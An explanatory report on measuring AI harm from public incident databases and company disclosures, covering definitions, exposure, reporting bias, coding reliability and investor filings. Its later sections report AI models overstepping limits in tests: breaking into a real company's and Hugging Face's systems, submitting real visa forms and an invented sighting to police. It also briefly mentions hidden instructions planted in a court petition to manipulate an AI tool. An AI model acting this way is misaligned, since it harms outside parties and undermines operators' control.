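# Using public incident reports to assess systemic risk from AI systems

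## What systemic risk means and where public evidence about it comes from

AI incident monitoring is the collection and analysis of records of harm involving AI systems. Regulators, researchers and insurers use it to learn which harms are growing and whether any threaten a whole market or society as well as the people directly involved. The records are mostly news articles, company statements, test results, complaints and online posts, and they weren't designed to measure harm.

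Suppose reports of chatbots giving dangerous medical advice double within a year. The chatbots may have become more harmful, or people may be using them twice as much. Doctors and relatives may have become better at recognising when a chatbot contributed to an injury, or journalists may have started reporting cases they would have passed over a year earlier. Santoro (2026) describes a version of this problem in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* and points out that the competing explanations call for very different policies but look identical in the data. A regulator could therefore respond to growing use as if the product had become more dangerous, or dismiss a real increase in danger as the result of press attention.

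### Incidents, hazards and exposure

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that develops common standards for its member states, has proposed a vocabulary for these events. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Harm to health includes psychological injury, and harm to property includes financial loss. Use includes deliberate misuse. Because the definition also covers development, a developer who trains a model on proprietary material may cause an incident before anyone has deployed the model.

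A hazard is an event or condition in which an AI system could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm but for chance or a late intervention. Suppose a company gives a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, permission to delete files it doesn't need to touch. That permission is a hazard. If the agent tries to erase the company's code and an engineer who happens to be watching stops it in time, that is a near miss. If the code is erased, that is an incident. A report is a single account of an event, so if five newspapers cover the loss and the engineer posts about it, there are six reports of one incident.

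Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, whereas Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them as incidents, in keeping with the literature on industrial safety. Wei and Heim also observe that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Two analysts with the same files could therefore publish different totals, each correct under its own definition. The OECD's definition has the advantage that every incident involves actual harm.

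Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences; for example, an explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk if the plant is in a crowded district. A count of past incidents can help estimate the probability of future ones, but it provides no information about severity unless someone has also recorded how bad each incident was.

To turn a count of incidents into a probability, an analyst also has to know how often harm could have happened. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, call this exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm to occur. The unit might be a conversation, an agent's working session or a mile of driving. Santoro explains that self-driving cars are the easy case because regulators can observe both crashes and miles, and calculate crashes per million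 miles. For deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video that imitate real people), it is unclear even what to count. An analyst could count the files that people generate, the people who see them, or the settings in which a fake could do damage, but no registry holds any of these numbers.

### How harms become reports

Raw incident counts, Mengesha and colleagues argue, mix together the propensity of people to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per unit of use. A simple product expresses the relation:

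**expected reports = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting probability**

Harm per exposure is the number of harms divided by the number of opportunities for harm. Reporting probability is the chance that a harm that has occurred appears in the analyst's source, so it differs between sources such as a newspaper archive and a complaints register.

This example applies the product to the chatbot puzzle, using invented numbers. In the starting year, people hold one million medical conversations with chatbots, one conversation in 10,000 ends in harm, and the press reports one harm in ten. That makes 100 harms and ten expected reports. Each of the changes below raises the expected number of reports to 20.

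| What changed | Conversations | Harms per 10,000 conversations | Harms | Reporting probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1 million | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| More harmful systems | 1 million | 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| More use | 2 million | 1 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Better detection | 1 million | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| More press attention | 1 million | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
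| Much more use of safer systems | 4 million | 0.5 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

When the systems become more harmful, the number of victims and the danger of each conversation both double. When use doubles, the number of victims also doubles, but each user's risk stays the same. Neither better detection nor more press attention changes the number of victims. The last row is the hardest to interpret from headlines, because reports and victims have both doubled while each conversation has become half as dangerous.

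Detection and press attention produce identical rows because both affect the reporting probability. That probability is the chance that someone recognises the chatbot's part in the harm, multiplied by the chance that the press reports a recognised case. If those chances start at 50% and 20%, the reporting probability is the original 10%. It would rise to 20% if every case were recognised, or if the press reported 40% of recognised cases. Telling these two changes apart requires information from outside the count of reports, such as hospital records that do not depend on what editors find interesting.

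The count of reported cases can also stay the same when the rate of harm changes. If harm per conversation doubles in the same year that journalists lose interest and report half the share of cases they did before, the count stays at ten.

Three conditions limit how much an analyst can rely on this formula. The expected number of reports is an average, so if harms occur independently, a year with ten expected reports will often have seven or thirteen, and a rise from two reports to four may be due to chance. The count must include each harm only once, so an analyst has to merge the five newspaper articles about the deleted code before applying the formula. The reporting probability is also an average, taken over different kinds of harm. A newspaper is far more likely to report a death than a bout of anxiety, so a shift in the kind of harm can change the count even when the number of harms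 stays the same.

### Senses of systemic risk

Systemic risk has a narrow legal meaning in Europe, an older meaning in finance and a looser one in discussions of technology and society. Even a real doubling of harms does not necessarily amount to a systemic risk.

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the products that other companies build on a model. Article 51 sets out which general-purpose models count as carrying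 systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) to train it. Under this definition, a purpose-built algorithm that wrongly cut off welfare payments across a whole country would pose no systemic risk, regardless of how many households it harmed, because it is not a general-purpose model.

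*Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), by the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board, came out of the financial crisis that began in 2007. It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that arises from an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously damage the real economy. Under this definition, a fall in asset prices can make millions of people poorer without being a systemic event, but it becomes one if it weakens banks so much that they cut lending. The guidance bases an institution's systemic importance on its size, whether others could replace its services, and its links to the rest of the system. It adds that institutions too small to matter individually can matter as a group if they get into trouble at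 the same time.

*AI and systemic risk* (2025), a report by the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors financial stability in the EU, describes how a small trigger can bring down a system in which everyone has the same exposure. If many institutions rely on one AI model or data source, a flaw in it could make them all fail together. A shortage of substitutes has a similar effect. The committee's example is a faulty update to ordinary software from the security company CrowdStrike, which disabled millions of Windows devices worldwide. This is still thin evidence about AI, because the committee calls its list of relevant AI features speculative and reasons more from mechanisms and analogies than from recorded AI failures.

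In its widest sense, systemic harm includes harm that occurs without any breakdown. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to look for systemic risks, including damage to civic discourse, elections and the well-being of minors. Such harm is spread thinly over many people and may have no specific date, so it is hard to record in a list of events. Perset and Aranda partly account for it by allowing that an accumulation of smaller incidents could lead to a serious one. The most severe category on their scale is the AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

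All these uses of the term involve scale. In the general sense, systemic risk is the risk of harm at the scale of a society or market. Harm can reach that scale because a system has wide reach, because many parties depend on one another or on the same supplier, or because a single event is catastrophic. The AI Act's legal definition is narrower.

*Name it to tame it*, the OECD's short guide to its definitions, treats the severity and scope of a harm as separate dimensions. For example, Wei and Heim list a scam in which general-purpose AI helped criminals take $25.6 million. The loss is serious for the victim, but it does not by itself interrupt credit, payments or public services for anyone else. The same technique used against thousands of firms could cause that kind of wider disruption.

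Suppose most of a country's banks use the same AI model to assess loan applications, and an update makes it slightly too strict. No applicant suffers anything worse than a refusal, and few would think of calling a journalist. But lending falls across the country in the same week, and businesses that depend on credit start to cut back. A database of dramatic events might well miss this fall in lending, though it would contain the scam.

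### Why analysts rely on public evidence

Some laws now require companies to report harms, but most of the reports go to authorities that have no duty to publish them. In the European Commission's consolidated text of the EU AI Act, *Article 73* requires providers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to report serious incidents, which include deaths, to national authorities, which notify the Commission. Under *Article 55*, reports about general-purpose models with systemic risk go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues find no mandate to consolidate these reports or share them with the public. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. California exempts its reports on critical safety incidents from its public records law, although the state legislature must receive a yearly summary from January 2027, according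 to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Outsiders therefore have to rely on what others choose to make public.

Companies publish figures about their own systems, and they usually have the only full records of use. For example, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues use this figure, which an outsider could hardly have produced.

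Academics and government institutes test AI systems under controlled conditions. Their results provide evidence about harm per exposure, but a test failure remains a hazard until it harms someone.

Customers complain to companies and consumer agencies, often about losses too small for newspapers to report. A complaint records what one person believes happened, and many people with a grievance never complain.

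Users also describe failures on social media and in forums, sometimes within hours and with screenshots. These posts can give early warning of a new problem, but few have been independently checked, and users may repost a striking case hundreds of times.

Finally, non-profit groups and the OECD gather news articles into incident databases, which now hold thousands of entries. These databases are the broadest public record of AI harm, but Mengesha and colleagues caution that they capture only a fraction of it and over-represent sudden, dramatic events that the press covered in English.

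## How news reports become entries in incident databases

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID). Incident 2 in the database is an accident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, where a machine punctured a can of bear repellent and dozens of workers needed treatment. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando et al., 2025) reproduces the entry beside two of the news articles it is based on. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated and one was in critical condition, while according to the other, 24 were sent to hospital. To turn these articles into one entry, someone had to find them, decide that the accident qualified as an AI incident, recognise that both described the same event, and then code the type and severity of the harm.

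### Finding, admitting and merging reports

The AI Incident Database (AIID) had no mandatory reports to draw on when it began. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant took keywords from an existing list of links, ran Google searches and read the promising results on the first three pages. An accident covered only by a small local paper was unlikely to be included. Today anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. The total was 6,173 reports as of May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

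A case definition is the written rule for deciding whether an event counts as an incident. Under the AIID's current rule, set out in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), editors check whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source supports the essential facts. To judge causation, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system doesn't have to be the main cause.

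The rule excludes many things that people might loosely call AI failures. A false legal citation in a private draft doesn't count until a lawyer files it with a court. A chatbot outage doesn't count, even if thousands of people complain, unless it causes further harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, the AIID records the near miss as an incident, but the OECD would not call it one. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the AIID usually records nothing.

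The warehouse accident easily meets the criteria for a specific event and for harm, but the role of AI is less clear. In the passages that Russo and colleagues quote, one article mentions an "automated machine" and the other a robot, and neither explains how AI was involved. An editor applying the 2026 guide strictly might want more evidence. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, with a growing set of rules, so editors have judged entries from different years by different rules. Part of any long-run trend in the number of entries may therefore come from these changes.

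Editors next merge reports of the same event, a step called deduplication. Atherton and McGregor tell them to attach a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry to the original incident. The version of the AIID that Russo and colleagues used contained 3,805 reports of 815 incidents, an average of 4.7 per incident. Counting each report as a separate incident would have inflated the total by that factor, with the largest overcounts for the events that journalists covered most.

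AIID editors match reports to incidents by hand. Russo and colleagues tested software that could help by suggesting matches, though an editor would still make the decision. The software converts the text of each report and existing incident into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks the incidents by how close they are to the new report. Using the full description as well as the title improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points. Titles alone are a weak guide. For example, a reader could easily take the Amazon headlines about 54 workers treated and 24 workers hospitalised for two different accidents.

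### People, software and three different totals

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software at every stage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts with Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, discards those that appear irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a potential harm.

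To remove duplicates, the software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and a third model checks whether any of them describes the same event. However, the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. If a safety regulator had fined the warehouse's owner six months after the accident, the AIID would have filed the news under Incident 2, but the OECD monitor might well have counted a second incident.

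The software also makes mistakes that a human editor would probably catch. In December 2025 an automated system landed a small plane in Colorado during an emergency, and nobody was hurt. The OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) classes this as an incident because AI "directly led to harm avoidance", although the OECD's definition requires harm. More recent explanations on the OECD site also refer to a possible "beneficial use" label, which would suit the landing better. Another OECD entry classes job losses as an AI incident while describing the information as "unverified and anonymous". Cases like these are a reason to read a sample of entries before relying on the total, though a few of them can't establish an error rate.

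A third collection, AIAAIC, stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". The name is broader than the other two because it can include algorithms that are not AI and controversies that involve no harm. In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2023) compared AIAAIC's fields with the AIID's and found that AIAAIC gave only the year of an event, while the AIID had fields for beginning and end dates. This difference makes it harder to tell whether entries in the two collections describe the same event.

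| Database | Inclusion rule | What one entry stands for |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near miss in which an AI system played a part | A specific event or traceable episode, as editors define it |
| OECD monitor | News of an event in which AI led to harm, or plausibly could | A cluster of news articles, as software groups them |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | An incident or a controversy |

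The AIID's incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). In September the OECD site listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many. Most of that gap probably comes from how the two databases collect and count entries rather than from differences in harm. The OECD's total includes hazards, such as a study in which AI agents developed their own shorthand inside a simulation, which the AIID's rule would exclude from its incidents. Software can also scan far more news than a few editors can, and it leaves more duplicates. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since, so a comparison across that date may mix two sets of rules.

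Analysts also cannot add the databases' totals together, because the databases draw on much of the same news. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common format for incidents in that field, which would make overlapping entries easier to spot.

### How language models code the entries

Entries in plain prose are hard to count by type or severity, so the MIT AI Incident Tracker adds codes for both to the AIID's records. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), a language model first reads the reports, summarises them and lists the harms. It then assigns the incident to one of seven broad risk domains, such as discrimination or malicious use, and to a narrower subdomain. It also codes whether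 a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. The tracker would presumably code the warehouse accident as an unintentional failure after deployment.

The model rates severity in a second, separate request. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* describes a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with a rating for each type of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. For this step the model receives only the structured list of harms. Mylius removed the original reports because their commentary had contributed to wrong ratings. One of the Amazon articles, for example, includes the remark that the company "hardly is at fault", which has no bearing on how badly the workers were hurt. The drawback is that if the first step leaves out the worker in critical condition, the severity ratings can't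 account for that worker's injuries.

To check the codes, researchers compare them with human judgements. Simple percentage agreement can mislead. Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into severe and not severe, each calls ten of them severe, and they agree on 90. Two people who handed out those labels at random would still agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

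The chance-corrected agreement here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For ordered ratings such as severity, researchers often use a weighted version that penalizes each disagreement by the square of the gap between the ratings, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of how consistently people and language models code incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded ten incidents, then agreed on consensus labels through discussion. Before the discussion, their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU AI Act's risk tiers. Eight language models then coded the same incidents, and several agreed with the consensus on severity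 at least as well as the two reviewers had initially agreed with each other.

This gives only limited support for automated coding, because an agreement of 0.31 is a low standard to meet. The comparison also favours the models somewhat, since a consensus between two people should contain fewer stray judgements than either person's first attempt. On the EU risk tiers, four of the eight models did worse than chance. The best model caught up after the team rewrote the instructions, but the team tested it on the same ten incidents it had used to find the problems. The Initiative plans a larger study with separate incidents held back for testing.

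People already use the codes to identify trends. An older page, also titled MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, reported that the share of incidents in the EU's "unacceptable" tier had risen every year since 2022, reaching 4% in 2025. With roughly 100 new entries a quarter, 4% of a year's incidents is fewer than 20. A few wrong codes could create or erase the trend, and the models performed worst on the tier field. Severity ratings have a similar problem, since Mylius's spot-checks in 2025 suggested that about a fifth of incidents were rated one or two points away from a human's rating.

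Even when incidents are coded accurately, changes in each type's share can be misleading. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current tracker page shows a falling proportion of incidents due to AI systems that lacked capability or robustness, while image, voice and video generators now account for around half of incidents. If deepfake stories multiply, the shares of other types can fall even as those incidents become more common.

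### What one entry stands for

Each row in a database adds one to the total, regardless of how many people it covers. These four entries all come from the batch that the AIID added between May and July 2026:

| Entry | Reported scale |
|---|---|
| Scam using a cloned voice of a man's daughter | One family, $13,000 |
| Wrongful bans by Discord's automated moderation | More than 8,000 users |
| Investment scam network | 15,500 web domains |
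| Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey | Millions of people without an urgent warning |

The OECD monitor also has a single entry for a face-search company that left more than nine million facial images exposed. A chart of incidents per year counts each of these entries equally.

Some very large harms add nothing to the incident count. Atherton and McGregor direct editors to treat a statistical pattern as an "issue", roughly the OECD's "hazard", if nobody can resolve it into identifiable events. Suppose a company discloses that 100,000 conversations with its chatbot went dangerously wrong last year but describes no individual cases. Editors would add no incidents to the database based on that disclosure, though they would add one if one of those users then sued.

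Journalists often merge separate incidents into one story and leave out the details that database editors would need to separate them, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025). One entry in the AI Incident Database covers a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Another covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not determine when that incident began or ended, and they see no obvious answer to whether each family's case should count as a separate incident.

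Bundling can also raise the total. The AIID allows an entry for a whole campaign alongside entries for single events within it, if both help people find the records. A fraud ring with three well-documented victims could therefore produce four entries. This is sensible for an archive, but an analyst counting incidents has to keep either the ring's entry or the victims' entries and drop the rest.

### Which harms get in

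Atherton and McGregor expect their own database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. The best evidence on language comes from Kosovo. While looking into manipulated media around the country's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases that outlets abroad had mostly ignored. As a result, the batch for May to July 2026 contains at least 15 entries from Kosovo, including 14 of the batch's 25 entries on political influence. Local journalists had covered these events, but they were missing from the database until Atherton searched for them, and most other small countries have had no such search.

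The same episode affects the trend over time. The AIID added 101, 108, 109 and 148 entries in four successive quarters, going by the numbering in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025, his next roundup and the one for mid-2026. The Kosovo entries alone equal more than a third of the final jump. In the formula for expected reports, one editor's curiosity raised the reporting probability for one country, while the harm stayed the same. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

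The skew towards acute events comes partly from the case definition, which requires a specific event. In the mid-2026 batch, Atherton grouped 27 entries under scams and impersonation and five under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. These counts don't prove a skew, because nobody knows the true proportions. But an algorithm that scores job applicants can affect far more people than a faked phone call, and most of those people will never learn that it affected them.

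Journalists are also more likely to report dramatic harms. Of the batch's 11 entries on dangerous advice, reinforced delusions, self-harm and violence linked to chatbots, at least eight involve a killing, an attack, a suicide or an attempted suicide. Bad advice that wastes a month of someone's time or worsens an illness is presumably much more common, but it rarely leads to a police report that a journalist could find.

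However, newsworthy events are not always severe. Two entries in the same batch concern scammers who sent Florida families AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs and asked for money to pay the vet. Database editors can include only incidents that somebody has published, and missing dogs are the kind of story local news covers. To measure how much the databases miss, researchers need an independent record, such as mandatory reports of crashes involving automated vehicles or companies' filings to investors.

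### Why the counts still have some value

Incident databases can help answer some questions that don't require a complete or representative sample. But they are a poor basis for ranking companies by safety, and Atherton and McGregor caution against using them that way without a defensible figure for exposure.

A verified count gives a minimum for the true total. If 54 workers needed treatment after the warehouse accident, then such machines have injured at least 54 people, however many other accidents went unreported. The AIID records allegations without ruling on them, so an analyst should count only the cases with an admission, a court finding or an official investigation, and remove overlapping entries. Legal errors are good candidates for such a count. In at least four entries from the mid-2026 batch, lawyers reportedly received sanctions over filings with apparently invented citations,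 and an analyst can confirm each case from the court orders.

Entries also contain details about causes that a count of incidents lacks. One entry from May 2026 concerns a Meta support chatbot that reportedly let attackers take over prominent Instagram accounts. Another company could learn from that case alone to check whether its own support bot can change account credentials. These details are limited because outside reporters rarely see a system's design or logs. One coding scheme that Paeth and colleagues describe therefore marks each technical cause as known or potential.

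A single well-documented case can show that a new kind of harm is possible. In May 2026, someone reportedly tried to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu by hiding instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court. Courts elsewhere that use similar tools have reason to test them now, before anyone estimates how often this happens. But some incidents enter databases years after they occur. The batch that includes the Brazilian petition also includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021, which followed a facial recognition lead.

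## What companies disclose about their own systems

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7 had broken into a real company's systems during a security test. The AI Incident Database now lists the breach among the incidents involving Claude. Most entries start with a report from a journalist or a victim, but this one exists because Anthropic searched its own logs and published what it found.

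Developers have the fullest records of their own systems, but they choose where to look and what to publish. A disclosure's value as evidence therefore depends on who chose what to measure, whether it includes a denominator (such as the number of users or test runs), and whether outsiders can check the result.

| Type of disclosure | Who chooses what to measure | Denominator | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
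| System cards and risk reports | The developer | Sometimes, as a number of test runs | Others can repeat some tests on the released model |
| Misuse and threat reports | The developer's investigators | Usually none | Victims or police may confirm a case |
| Prevalence figures | The developer | Yes, users or conversations | Rarely possible without the conversations |
| Incident post-mortems | The developer, sometimes under outside pressure | Sometimes | Affected parties and invited investigators |
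| Securities filings | The company, within securities law | None | Regulators and courts can punish misleading statements |

### Test results and risk reports

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, safeguards and behaviour in tests. In a risk report, the developer uses such tests to judge how dangerous the model is. In a February 2026 assessment, Anthropic described new tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the models sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help to efforts to develop chemical weapons. Anthropic judged the risk from models acting largely on their own to be low but not negligible.

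The test result is good evidence that a hazard exists, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. The "low" rating deserves less weight, because it rests on the judgement of a company that wants to sell the model. Comparisons with older system cards also need care, because if the company didn't run the same test on earlier models, the hazard may have been present in them but undetected.

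Outsiders can rarely check a company's verdict on its own systems. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appeared. Anthropic had also redacted one incident from the report that the article covers. The 133 million figure measures exposure to a hazard, not the number of harms.

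### Misuse reports and prevalence figures

In a misuse report, a developer describes criminals and other abusers it has caught using its models. Mediafax's *Inteligenţa artificială devine o unealtă majoră pentru infracţiuni, avertizează Anthropic* summarises one that Anthropic published in August 2025. A criminal group used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations in a single month, among them medical institutions and emergency services, and demanded ransoms of more than $500,000. Other cases involved romance scams and North Korean workers who got jobs by fraud. Anthropic blocked the accounts in each case it investigated, updated its detection tools and passed information to the authorities.

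The report supports a count of at least 17 victims for that one group, but it can't show how many other groups Anthropic missed. Anthropic also suggested that the same patterns probably exist across all advanced models. That is plausible, since criminals can switch products, but Anthropic's investigators have full records only for Claude.

Prevalence figures have a denominator. OpenAI, for example, has estimated the share of its users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning. According to the technology site The Biggish, Anthropic found that its assistant distorted a user's view of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, and that the rate was rising. The site also describes a sampling problem. As models get better at basic tasks, people send less feedback about ordinary failures, so troubling conversations make up a larger share of the feedback that remains. The site is a weak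 source, but this problem would affect any company that relies on user feedback.

Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a year and ten of them are harmful, or one in 1,000. The next year ten are harmful again, but the model makes fewer simple mistakes, so users submit 2,000 fewer ratings about them. The rate in the sample rises to one in 800, although the model has not become more harmful. An outsider who sees only the two published rates can't tell that the increase came from the drop in ratings.

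### Incident post-mortems

Anthropic began the search that uncovered the Opus 4.7 breach after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, or about one for every 47,000 runs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a later review covered 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, or about one for every 120 million.

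The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, presumably because the wider review added many transcripts in which a break-in was never likely. The drop does not show that Claude became safer. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so the most informative denominator would be the number of that partner's tests that ran with a live internet connection. The numerator is also uncertain, because Anthropic counted four separate runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company as one incident.

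Anthropic's explanation also changed over time. In July, it attributed the breaches to a misunderstanding with the partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, so Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic identified two faults in the model. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. Coding the cause as a misconfigured test would explain how Claude reached the internet but not why it kept attacking.

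Anthropic has since given METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to investigate. This is a much stronger check than a published summary, but it still depends on the company's cooperation. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it.

### Counting the visa applications

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published an account of milder cases in which its models had acted on outside websites in ways nobody intended. In one test, Anthropic asked an unreleased model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to open or closed by accident, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form.

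Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, which paraphrases the account, gives the number of submissions only as "several". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, the familiar figure of 20 visa applications comes from a State Department spokesman, who added that the department did not process them because all 20 were incomplete. Press accounts disagree about the year in which 19 of the applications were submitted. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates them to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026, which seems more likely. Both date the remaining application to May 2026.

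The total also depends on how an incident is defined. An analyst could count 20 submissions, or one episode in which the same fault recurred. Under the OECD's definition there may be no incident, because nobody appears to have suffered harm. By contrast, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that new US federal guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected.

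In another case, on 18 July, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, came across a web page asking for information about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented sighting. PJ Media reports that a spam filter caught the message before homicide investigators saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the Philadelphia police nine days after that, on 7 October. Anthropic believes that the model was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The police can confirm that they received the tip, but assessing Anthropic's explanation requires access to the transcript.

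Anthropic left out the names of the outside organisations, at the request of some of them. The State Department and the Philadelphia police identified themselves, so outsiders can check those two cases but have no similar way to check the rest. Readers also cannot calculate a rate from the press accounts, which omit the number of test runs Anthropic searched and the share of such cases its search would catch. Because the cases come from testing, they provide little evidence of how often customers' agents do the same.

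In the passage that PJ Media quotes, Anthropic says it began its search in July with cybersecurity tests, then extended it to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It looked first for breaches as severe as those it had disclosed in the summer, found no more, and then looked for milder cases. The October cases came from this wider search with a lower severity threshold, so they are not evidence that Claude's behaviour was getting worse.

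### What companies tell their investors

Companies that sell shares to the US public have less freedom to withhold information, because they must describe their main risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and can face legal liability for misleading statements. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 annual filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. But many of the descriptions were generic, so the increase doesn't establish that investors learned about specific harms.

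*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared the filings with recorded incidents. It used 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. A language model assigned each incident, and each passage about AI risk in the filings, to one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human coder's (kappa = 0.92).

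For 1,901 of the incidents, the researchers had a company's filings from both before and after the event. They checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately:

| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Risk type not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed afterwards** | 845 | 99 |
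| **Not disclosed afterwards** | 7 | 950 |

For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. The other half is a generous estimate of what investors learned, because a general warning about the type of risk counts as disclosure even if the company never mentions the incident. Companies reported the incident itself in their filings in only 33 cases (1.7%).

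The share of incidents that companies had not warned investors about depends on how closely a warning must match the incident. With seven broad risk categories instead of 24 narrow ones, the share is 42%. If a warning about any AI harm counts, it falls to 26%.

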